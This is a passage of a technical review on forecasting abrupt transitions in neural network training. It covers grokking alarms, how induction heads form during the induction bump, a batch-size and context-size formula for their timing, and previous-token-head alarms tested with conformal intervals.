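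Golwala chose the ILDR threshold on a single seed and kept it fixed. In single runs on other settings, the lead time ranged from 14,800 steps for S₅ to zero for multiplication when the network trained on half of the pairs. With 40% of the pairs, the alarm came 500 steps after grokking. Golwala argues that with plenty of data, the representations reorganise at almost the same time as accuracy rises. The alarm rule may also have delayed the alarms, because these networks grokked at around step 3,000, when the rule takes its baseline.

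### A comparison of 53 measures

The studies' lead times are hard to compare because each study uses its own networks and its own definition of an alarm. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies the same procedure to 53 measures, using a hidden Markov model to test how well each one reveals the phases of training. The measures are computed from networks' parameters, representations or outputs.

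A hidden Markov model assumes that training is always in one of a few hidden states. Each state produces measurements scattered around its own average, and at every step training has some probability of moving to another state. Suppose a measure reads 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 at successive checkpoints. A model with two states would probably put the first three checkpoints in one state and the last three in the other. It infers the averages, scatter and switching probabilities from the measurements, without labels for when any ability appeared. A measure is good if the inferred boundaries match the real transitions.

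The researchers used modular addition and a new multilingual version of it, in which they could move the transitions closer together or further apart by changing the share of training data in each language. When the transitions overlapped, all 53 measures recovered the phases less well. The measures most consistently among the best were prediction entropy (how evenly the network spreads probability over the possible answers), the effective number of dimensions in a principal component analysis, and the local learning coefficient.

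Recovery also got worse when the researchers fitted the hidden Markov model directly to validation accuracy, which records the transitions themselves, so part of the failure probably lies in that model rather than the measures. The comparison also tests how well a measure divides up a training run, which is easier than forecasting because the model can use measurements from after a transition to decide where it began. Overlapping transitions are likely to be a problem outside toy tasks too, since a network that learns from varied data can acquire several abilities in close succession.

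## What forms inside a language model during the induction bump?

The induction bump occurs in language models trained on ordinary text, including some with billions of parameters, whereas the grokking experiments use small networks trained on artificial tasks. Researchers know a good deal about the circuit that forms at the same time as the bump. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied the bump in 34 transformers, the smallest with one layer and the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They linked it to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to improve its predictions without any change to its weights.

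### How two heads complete a repeated sequence

Barez and colleagues use the sequence A B C A B, after which the model should predict C, to explain why an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At the third position, the previous-token head attends to the token before, B, and adds a record of it, so that position now holds both "C" and "preceded by B". At the fifth position, the induction head forms a query from the current token, B, and compares it with a key at each earlier position. The key at the third position matches because of the record, so the induction head attends mainly to C and copies it to the output, which raises the logit for C. The procedure is the same for any tokens, so it also works on sequences that never occurred in the training data.

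A single layer of ordinary attention can't pick out the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A head in the first layer scores an earlier position using only the current token, the token at that position and the distance between them. In both A B C A B and B A C A B, the current token is B and C is two places back, so C gets the same score. But C should get most of the attention only in the first sequence, because in the second the earlier B is followed by A.

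In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported testing this description on two-layer transformers. It accounted for almost all of the previous-token head's contribution to the loss, but only part of the induction head's. Replacing the previous-token head's attention pattern with perfect attention to the previous token preserved 99% of that head's contribution. An idealised induction head that attended only to exact matches and to the first token preserved about 65%, and allowing it to match two tokens in a row added another 10%.

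The circuit also takes a different form in some models. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an earlier head that finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, so the induction head can attend to the token after it. A monitor that tracks only previous-token heads could miss this version.

### Measuring the heads and their effect

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, which a model can predict only by copying from earlier in the sequence. The head must attend to the right token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give a simple formula for the prefix-matching score. For s random tokens followed by the first s − 1 of them again, it is

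(1/(s − 1)) · Σᵢ A(s + i → i + 1), for i from 1 to s − 1

where A(x → y) is the attention that position x pays to position y. In A B C A B, s is 3. If the second A gives 0.9 of its attention to the first B, and the second B gives 0.7 to C, the score is 0.8. A high score doesn't guarantee copying. In the models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its logit.

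Their in-context learning score measures how much context helps the model as a whole:

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

Loss is usually lower at the 500th token, so the score is normally negative, and a more negative score means more in-context learning. The paper reverses the subtraction in places, as do some later papers, which call the result the token-loss difference. A score of −0.4 and a token-loss difference of 0.4 nats both mean that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, on a geometric average.

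### The bump

In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens, then rose to roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion. It stayed near that level for the rest of training in both small and large models. Induction heads formed abruptly in the same window, which covers 1–2% of training for a large model. The window came somewhat earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, in the models with six layers or fewer that Olsson and colleagues trained for the study. Ordinary one-layer models formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

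The training loss also fell faster for a while, making a visible bump in a curve that otherwise flattens steadily. Repetition is common enough in text for better predictions of it to lower the average loss visibly, whereas a change in a narrow skill such as arithmetic would hardly show over so many tokens. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became much better during the bump at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had come after "Mrs" both times before.

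The bump is a sign that induction heads are forming, but it gives no advance warning, because the loss drops faster only once the heads have started to improve predictions. The prefix-matching score has a similar limitation, since it measures the induction head's own attention pattern. A forecaster would need an earlier signal, such as a previous-token head, or a way to calculate from the data and training settings when induction heads will form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) investigates when and why they form.

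Early signs were also harder to detect in the large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each, at doubling intervals. For most of these models, only one snapshot, at about 4.3 billion tokens, fell inside the window. The small models had a snapshot roughly every 50 million tokens, so the evidence that the changes coincide is much stronger for them.

### Whether the heads cause the improvement

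Events in the same window may share a cause. Perhaps a model first learns at this point to combine heads across layers, which would let induction heads and other mechanisms form together. To test the link, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to build. In a "smeared key" model, each head can blend the key at position j with the one before it:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

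Each head learns its own α, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A B, if σ(α) is 0, the key at C is the key for B. A single head can then match the current B to that position and copy C, without a previous-token head.

One-layer models with smeared keys went through the transition. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models with the same training. This is good evidence that, in small models, the transition depends on heads being able to match on the preceding token. But smeared keys would also help any other mechanism that uses the preceding token, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate induction heads.

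To test the heads directly, Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations across snapshots of the small models. For each head, they ran the model once to record its attention patterns, then ran it again with those patterns fixed and the head's output set to zero. In small attention-only models (transformers without MLP layers), almost all in-context learning came from induction heads from the start of the transition onwards. For most of the other heads, removal increased measured in-context learning. They suggest that damaging ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for context to help with, so the score can improve when the model gets worse.

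They ran no ablations on the full-scale models, and their own grading of the evidence reflects this.

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

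They also think the case is stronger for the transition than for the end of training. The mechanism could change while the score stays constant, because the loss at the 50th token keeps improving and a further 0.4 nats becomes harder to gain.

### Why the change is abrupt

An induction circuit is useful only when several parts work together. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how this affects training with a toy model that has to learn a product of three quantities, a·b·c. If these are single numbers that all start at 0.1, with a target of 1 and squared error, the gradient pushes a upwards with a strength of only about 0.01, because the push is proportional to b·c. If b and c are already 1, the push is 0.9. Each part therefore learns slowly while the others are small and faster once they have grown, much like the weights in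 the deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues.

Singh and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a small image-labelling task. Each sequence showed two images with randomly assigned labels, then another copy of one of the images, and the network had to give its label. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time because the network had learned only to choose one of the two labels in the sequence. Accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

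Singh and colleagues then repeated the training while "clamping" parts of the circuit. From the first step, they fixed the activity of those parts to match what a finished circuit would produce, which let them see how the remaining parts learned.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | whole circuit | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
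| previous-token head | matching and copying | plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| copying | previous-token head and matching | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| previous-token head and copying | matching | closer to a smooth exponential |
| previous-token head and matching | copying | smooth exponential |

The abruptness largely disappeared when the network had only one part left to learn. Clamping during training provides better evidence for this explanation than ablating a finished network, because it changes the training process itself. However, the network was tiny, and the task involved only in-context learning.

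The three parts also explain some differences in timing. Adding more image classes delayed the transition by slowing the matching part, and adding more labels delayed it by slowing the copying part. Singh and colleagues suggest training the parts separately, which is much faster, to learn how a change in the data would affect the full network. This would predict whether the transition comes earlier or later, but not the training step at which it happens.

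The same experiments show that a measure of one part can jump along with the rest of the model, which is a problem for progress measures. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from ordinary training of the toy model, set b and c to their correct values, and calculated the loss to measure how far a had developed. This loss also dropped suddenly, even though a develops smoothly when b and c are held at those values throughout training. A forecaster who knew the toy model's equation could still predict when the jump would happen, as in the disjoint-PolyNet of Barak and colleagues, but a real induction circuit need not follow such a simple equation.

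Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found another source of delay. They generated each training sequence from its own random Markov chain, a set of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The best strategy is to count what came after earlier occurrences of the current symbol. If there are k symbols, the estimated probability that j comes next after i is

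(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i and Nᵢ is the number of times anything has. After A B A B A B A, B has followed A three times out of three, so the estimate for B is 4/5. A model that counted only how often each symbol occurs would favour A, which makes up four of the seven.

Two-layer transformers began by giving every symbol equal probability, then used the symbol frequencies, and after a long plateau switched rapidly to counting transitions. One-layer transformers never made the switch. When Edelman and colleagues trained on chains whose symbol frequencies carried no useful information, the network learned to count transitions much sooner, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. Learning to use symbol frequencies therefore seems to delay learning to count transitions.

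Their mathematical analysis of a simplified model is also relevant to choosing which part of the circuit to monitor. In that model, the second layer moves towards the solution on the first training step, while the first layer needs a second step to pick out the previous token. The evidence for this order is weaker in the full transformer, but a previous-token head need not always develop first.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove that when a modified transformer is trained on a minimal task, training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space. They find that three of these dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

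### What induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models, not only for literal copying. In their 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copied random sequences also performed more abstract tasks. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "July bird: 0", where the number depends on the kinds of words before it. This head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right kind.

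These examples show what some heads can do, but not how much a model relies on those heads. The dispute since then has been partly about what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much loss falls as the context gets longer. Many other researchers use the term to mean few-shot learning, in which the model continues a prompt that contains a few worked examples of a task.

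In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task. To identify them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, then inserted that average into prompts with shuffled example answers. Inserting a function-vector head's average output makes the correct answer more probable.

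The two kinds of head overlap somewhat, so Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. Removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed in larger models.

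Other ablations seem to contradict this. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing the top induction heads significantly reduced performance on language and pattern-recognition tasks. Yin and Steinhardt saw a similar effect when the induction heads they removed included some that were also function-vector heads, so the overlap between the two types may explain much of the disagreement. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division of labour in three more models, but the model that gained layers during training and the one that reused its layers both relied more on induction heads than the standard model did.

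The two kinds of head also appear at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads emerged around step 16,000 and then strengthened gradually. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from function-vector to induction. They speculate that induction heads help the function-vector mechanism form, which would make induction heads a precursor. But they examined only eight checkpoints per model and did not intervene during training.

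Şahin and colleagues intervened by training a billion-parameter model with a loss that left out every token the model could have predicted by copying from an earlier repetition, about 32% of the total. At step 5,000 it completed repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Its loss and token-loss difference didn't show the usual sudden changes. A control that left out the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5% accuracy, so the low accuracy was due to which tokens were left out.

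Yet the model learned tasks that require new answers, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries and their capitals. Its average accuracy on 34 such tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the correct answer never appeared among the examples, it outperformed the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%. Both models acquired this ability at about the same time. On tokens that copying can't predict, even the ordinary model's token-loss difference showed no sudden improvement.

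The main results come from one seed per condition, and the altered model still had some weak induction heads, which might have helped its other few-shot abilities develop. Still, this is the most direct evidence that the bump marks the arrival of copying and that other few-shot abilities can develop without it. Someone who correctly forecast the bump would therefore not have forecast those abilities.

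The number of induction heads that form also depends on whether the model has another way to copy. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a separate, purpose-built copying head formed 4 induction heads in a test on short sequences, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet copied better. Heads similar to induction heads can also take part in few-shot learning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traced how three models with three to four billion parameters assign examples to one of two classes, and found heads that match on the class instead of on an exact token.

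Learning to infer a task can involve several transitions. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on three tasks that assigned different labels to the same items. The network saw four labelled items from one task and had to label another. With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three jumps:

- At 30–40%, the network ignored the examples and relied on labels it had memorised for the item.
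- At about 75%, it also used the labels in the examples, but not which item each belonged to.
- At 100%, it combined each item with its label, using a first-layer pattern similar to that of a previous-token head.

The middle strategy works by elimination. In a simplified version with two tasks and no repeated labels, the network has two candidate answers, and it can rule one out if that label already belongs to another item in the prompt. With K classes of item, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1). The expected accuracy is 79% with 8 classes but only 56% with 32, compared with 50% from guessing between the candidates. Networks trained on the three-task version with 128 or more classes skipped the middle stage.

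With two heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly because the heads specialised in different strategies at the same time. One head's attention patterns still changed abruptly, including a shift around step 30,000 that was not visible in the accuracy curve.

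## Can the formation of induction heads be forecast?

Researchers have tried to forecast induction heads both from the training settings and from a previous-token head that forms earlier in the same run.

### A date from the batch size and context size

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, trained small models on web text, varying the batch size (the number of sequences in each training step) and the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence). They plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head over training, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and took the point where the flat first segment meets the steep second one as the time when induction heads form. Induction heads formed in fewer training steps when batches were larger or contexts were longer.

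The revised version of the paper, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, gives this formula for the number of steps:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the batch size and C is the context size. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of training steps before induction heads form by 23%, and doubling the context size cuts it by 35%. The fit used 35 models. Aoyama and colleagues trained 29 of them, with 50 to 350 million parameters, and the other six were Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed.

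With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, the numerator is about 574,000 and the denominator about 205, so induction heads should begin to form after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Pythia models train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, for which the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens.

### What the high correlation leaves uncertain

Across the 35 models, the predicted and observed dates, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. Converting steps into tokens multiplies both the prediction and the observation by B × C, which varied by a factor of thousands between models. The two numbers therefore rise together even if the predicted number of steps is poor.

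The revised paper reports the measured dates for six configurations, each trained with three seeds, so it's possible to check the formula directly.

| Batch size | Context size | Measured steps | Steps from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 |

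The formula's predictions for these six configurations, expressed in tokens on a logarithmic scale, have a correlation of 0.98 with the measurements. Guessing the same number of steps for every configuration and converting to tokens gives the same correlation, although the actual numbers of steps range from 810 to 20,300. Correlation measures only how close the points lie to a straight line, so it doesn't distinguish the formula from the constant guess.

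The formula still predicts the number of steps far better than a constant guess does. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to four-fifths of the models and predicted the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of steps. Individual predictions can still be far off. The worst prediction in the table is 1,800 steps for a transition that came at 2,900. Random variation doesn't explain an error that large, because the standard deviation between seeds was only 2–16%.

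Pythia shows the same problem. Howe probed five sets of Pythia checkpoints and found that at step 512, or 1.07 billion tokens, the highest prefix-matching score of any head was 0.019. At the next checkpoint, step 1,000, it was 0.93. Induction heads therefore formed between those two steps, so the formula's prediction of step 390 is too early by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. An error of that size is hard to see on a chart that runs from ten million to a billion tokens.

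*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found much the same in the billion-parameter Pythia model. At step 512, the head that later became its strongest induction head attended to the right token only 3.9 times as much as to other positions on average. By step 3,000, the ratio was 172.

The formula was fitted partly to Pythia models, so they were not an independent test of it. All six Pythia models have the same batch size and context size, and they are the only models in the fit with more than 350 million parameters. The evidence that model size doesn't matter in larger models therefore comes from a single combination of batch size and context size, and from checkpoints too far apart to show a modest difference.

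The OLMo models, another openly released family, are a harder test of the formula. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* excludes them on the grounds that their first checkpoint, at about 4 billion tokens, probably comes after the transition. But Howe found that a first-generation OLMo model's loss improved by only 0.71 nats on a repeated sequence at 8 billion tokens, and the improvement first exceeded 2 nats at 12 billion. The formula predicts the transition between 0.7 and 1.5 billion tokens, given OLMo's roughly two to four million tokens per step and context sizes between 1,024 and 4,096. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since the formula dates the first rise in prefix matching and Howe's threshold requires strong copying. But in Pythia both changes happened between the same two checkpoints, so the definitions probably don't explain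 a delay this long.

One possible reason is that the formula has no term for the learning rate. Aoyama and colleagues trained all their models with the same peak learning rate and on the same collection of web text. The exponents also aren't well established. The exponent for batch size was 0.51 in the first version of the paper and 0.37 in the revision. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 1,024 divides the predicted number of steps by 8.3 with the first exponent and by 4.7 with the second.

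The effect of context size may also reverse, as induction heads seemed to form later again at the longest contexts in further runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the benefits of longer contexts level off while finding the right earlier token keeps getting harder. This would fit a result by Muşat and colleagues, who proved that formation time grows quadratically with context length in a minimal task.

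### Whether induction heads will form at all

The same experiments address whether a model will form induction heads at all. None formed at context sizes of 4, 8 or 16, where repeated pairs of tokens are rare.

Aoyama and colleagues describe repetition with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens have all appeared before, so the frequency is 0.4. The pairs A B and E F recur, so two of those four repeats are reliable and the reliability is 0.5.

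They generated text with chosen values of frequency and reliability, using word-pair statistics from real text, and trained one model on each of 50 combinations. No model formed induction heads at 10% reliability, however often tokens recurred, but at 10% frequency, models formed them at every reliability tested above 10%. Reliability therefore seems to matter more, which makes sense because copying is useful only if the same token tends to follow again.

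This boundary doesn't apply directly to real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, passages of 64 tokens have an average reliability of only 7%, yet models trained with that context size did form induction heads. Repetition varies so much between passages that the standard deviation is larger than the average, so the most repetitive passages may be enough for the heads to form. In entirely synthetic data near the boundary, with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, induction heads formed only when the tokens fell into categories and had the uneven frequencies typical of natural language.

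Repetition also had little effect on timing. When Aoyama and colleagues reduced the share of passages containing a repeated pair, the prefix-matching score rose more slowly and ended lower, but it didn't start rising significantly later. At a share of 30%, it didn't rise at all. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the examples with the most influence on an induction head are spread evenly over training, not clustered around the jump. The head kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in a 100-step window during its formation. If the timing depends on the total amount of training so far and not on a few special examples, that helps explain why such a simple formula works.

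### The previous-token head as an alarm

Howe tried to use a previous-token head to predict the differences between seeds. The 30 transformers had two layers and learned an artificial language in which each token determines the probabilities for the next one and passages sometimes recur. Howe varied the distance between a passage and its repeat after a trial run showed that the first design let models succeed by looking back a fixed number of tokens.

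A run counted as having acquired induction once its loss was at least 2 nats lower on repeated text than on new text at two consecutive evaluations. A difference of 2 nats means the model gives the correct token about 7.4 times the probability. The alarm fired when a head in the first layer reached a previous-token score of 0.10. This score measures how strongly the head attends to the token immediately before the current one.

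The alarms fired in almost the same order as the runs acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995). The rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, compared with 975 for the alarms. In at least one run the loss rule fired 25 steps too late, even though Howe had chosen its threshold with full hindsight. Howe had originally planned to compare the two signals by rank correlation alone.

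The models' behaviour gave no useful early warning of the jump. They became slightly better at copying beforehand, but the timing of this improvement was almost unrelated to the timing of the jump (correlation of −0.03).

There wasn't much variation to predict, however. Howe had required the latest date to be at least 1.3 times the earliest, and the actual ratio was 1.31. Predicting step 6,525, the midpoint of the range, for every run would have given an error of at most 875 steps. The alarm allows a much more precise forecast, but only after about 85% of the wait is over.

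### Runs that cannot learn induction

Howe also trained 15 networks that could not acquire induction. Ten were trained on the same language without repeated passages, so copying did not improve their predictions. The other five had only one layer, which is too few to form the circuit.

The alarm didn't fire in any of the 15 runs. In the runs without repetition, the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form there anyway and cause false alarms. They didn't form, because the current token alone was enough to predict the next one, so attending to earlier tokens gave no benefit. This made the test easier than intended, because the precursor was missing along with the ability.

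### How the intervals work

Howe predicted that each run would acquire induction 975 steps after its alarm, and used split-conformal prediction to calculate a margin of error. This method measures how far the forecast was off in each of a set of calibration runs, where the outcome is known, and sorts these errors by size. If a new run comes from the same process as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short proof in which this is the central step.

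With 15 calibration runs, the new error can take any of 16 positions when ranked with the calibration errors. For 90% coverage, the margin's rank is 0.9 × 16 = 14.4, rounded up to 15, so the margin is the largest of the 15 calibration errors. The new error exceeds this margin only if it is the largest of the 16, which has a probability of 1/16, or about 6%.

The margin was about 150 steps either way, so the forecast was that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. It did in all 15 remaining runs. Howe acknowledges that this test wasn't blind.

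The 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. A particular set can give a margin that is too narrow. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives how much the true coverage varies between sets. If the margin is the largest of 15 errors, the true coverage has a 5% chance of being below 82%.

The guarantee also requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the runs would leave the probabilities unchanged. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) explains this requirement for its use of the method in radiotherapy. Runs that differ only in their random seed are exchangeable, but a run with a new learning rate or a wider network isn't exchangeable with the earlier ones, so researchers have to test whether the old interval still works.

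### Three blind tests

Howe ran that experiment three times, fixing the rule before each test.

| What changed | Forecast for induction | Runs within the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network and less repetition | 825–1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| A different artificial language | 825–1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| A new learning rate | 1.11–1.36 times the step of the alarm | 5 of 5 |

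None of the three tests produced a false alarm, though the first two included only three negative runs each. The alarm preceded induction in all 20 runs of those two tests.

These results are better than those of any grokking alarm, because Howe fixed both the alarm and the interval before the networks existed. However, the samples are small. At 95% confidence, the true coverage could be as low as 74% after ten successes out of ten, and as low as 55% after five out of five. The pass mark in the first test was also lenient. Howe required seven runs out of ten to fall within the interval, and a rule with a true coverage of only 70% would pass about 65% of the time.

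### Why the fixed delay failed

The forecast in the third test has a different form because the fixed delay of 975 steps had failed by then. Howe had considered the delay the weakest part of the rule and designed a study to find out what controls it. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and induction 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. If the usual gap is 975 steps, the first change extends it to about 2,200, so the original forecast would be more than 1,000 steps too early. The first two blind tests had succeeded because their changes hardly affected training speed.

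Howe then looked back over 80 runs and noticed that the ratio between the two steps was much more stable. The alarm fired at a median of 84.3% of the time to induction, and in half of the runs the figure was between 82.5% and 86.5%. The revised rule therefore predicts induction at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needed a new test. In the five runs at a new learning rate, which served as that test, induction came at 1.160 to 1.226 times the step of the alarm.

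Howe doesn't know why the ratio should be about 0.84. A constant ratio is roughly what one would expect if a lower learning rate slows every part of training by the same factor. The value depends on the alarm, which would fire earlier with a lower threshold. Some of the 80 runs are from another language, and Howe had to use a different alarm for them.

The new interval is much less precise than the old one. If the alarm fires at step 5,500, induction is forecast to arrive between steps 6,105 and 7,480. That range is 1,375 steps wide, compared with 300 under the fixed delay. The 30 original seeds were spread over 1,750 steps, so for runs with identical settings the new interval narrows the timing only a little. Its advantage is that it adjusts when the speed of training changes. The five observed ratios were close together, so more runs might justify a narrower interval.

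### A language that defeats the alarm

Besides supporting induction, a previous-token head helps a network when the next token depends on the last two tokens instead of only the last one, even if nothing repeats. Howe built a language with this two-token dependence to challenge the original rule, and predicted that the rule would fail.

An alarm based on the previous-token head was not a reliable predictor of induction. In ten runs that couldn't acquire induction, the head still formed and the alarm fired every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. The early gain in copying, a behavioural signal, didn't work by itself either, because it sometimes fired briefly when it shouldn't have.

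Howe had also specified in advance a combined alarm that fires only if both signals are present at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms in this language's ten blocked runs or in the first language's ten runs without repetition. It ranked ten runs that did acquire induction in exactly the right order, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. An alarm based on the first rise of the induction score also gave no false alarms and ranked the runs almost as well (0.988), but its lead time was only 550 steps.

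The combination works because either signal alone can be misleading. A previous-token head may be forming for another purpose, and a small improvement in copying may be temporary. Together, they are much stronger evidence that the induction circuit is forming. Choosing this combination requires knowing what the circuit does and what else its parts could be used for. A researcher who tested the simple alarm only on the first language would have concluded that it never gives false alarms.

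Getting the language right took several attempts. In one earlier version, the dependence on previous tokens was impossible to learn, so there was no reason for the heads to form. In another, there was so much else to learn that induction didn't appear before the runs ended.

Altogether, Howe counts 33 negative runs with no false alarms from the appropriate alarm, and calls the false-alarm rate "certified". But at 95% confidence, zero false alarms in 33 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 8.7%, which is above Howe's own limit of 5%. The result also depends on choosing the appropriate alarm for each language, because the simple alarm is reliable in one and useless in the other. Someone monitoring a model trained on ordinary text wouldn't know in advance which other uses its previous-token heads have.

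### What failed on 466 grokking runs

Howe developed these testing rules on an earlier collection of 466 grokking runs, which included transformers learning modular arithmetic and small networks classifying handwritten digits. Howe had altered the training in many of these runs, changing the time to grokking by up to a factor of about 100. Some alterations held the weight norm at a chosen level. Others added a loss term that favors similar representations of equivalent inputs, a method introduced in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026).

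The added term weakens the connection between the weight norm and grokking. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, Howe (2026) found that raising the held norm by 10 slowed grokking at least 31-fold in ordinary training, but only 1.22-fold with the term added. A monitor that relies on the norm should therefore work in ordinary runs but fail in runs with the added term.

In the handwritten-digit experiments, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs it hadn't seen, or 60% of the delay before grokking. It raised no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. In a later set of new runs, for which Howe had registered the predictions beforehand, the median warning was 18,000 steps. But when Howe set up the forecaster using only ordinary runs and applied it to altered ones, it gave no advance warning. The alterations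 had disrupted the same measurements that had prevented false alarms.

A simpler alarm, based only on the content of the network's representations, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps' warning in the altered runs, but it was prone to false alarms when some of the negative runs resembled successful ones. Howe got the best compromise by also requiring the weight norm to lie within a range that earlier experiments had shown to permit grokking. This alarm missed none of the altered runs and gave 12,400 steps' warning. Howe hadn't fitted the range to these runs, whereas thresholds fitted to either modular arithmetic or the digits didn't work on the other task.

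On modular arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% limit on false alarms. Some of the negative runs developed the right internal structure but, for other reasons, couldn't generalise. They showed more apparent progress than successful runs just before grokking, so any threshold low enough to flag the successful runs also flagged these.

The measure that looked like the best alarm in Howe's first validation needed no labelled data and gave 34,200 steps' warning of grokking. In the registered follow-up, however, it fired on new runs that never grokked. Howe examined individual runs and found that it was responding mostly to the alterations in training rather than to the approach of grokking.

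### Evidence from public checkpoints

Howe also checked whether previous-token heads form before induction heads in language models trained by other people. By step 512 in the Pythia models, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, about ten times its baseline, while induction was still absent. In four of the five sets of checkpoints, the previous-token score crossed its threshold before the best possible alarm based on training loss went off.

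Howe then applied the same thresholds, fixed in advance, to two generations of OLMo models, and in both models the previous-token head appeared before induction. The first-generation model had a previous-token score of 0.43 at 8 billion tokens, one checkpoint before it passed the threshold for copying. The second-generation model had a score of 0.22 at 1 billion tokens, when repetition still didn't lower its loss. It had acquired induction by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion.

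Xu didn't find this order in three models with about a billion active parameters. In one OLMo model, at least three induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, but Xu's milestone for previous-token heads wasn't reached until 117 billion. In the other two models, both milestones were reached at the same checkpoint. The disagreement probably comes from what each researcher counted. Xu's milestone requires 30 previous-token heads, whereas Howe looked at the single strongest one in the early layers. One such head may be enough for the circuit. The comparison shows that the precursor's apparent lead depends on how the precursor is defined.

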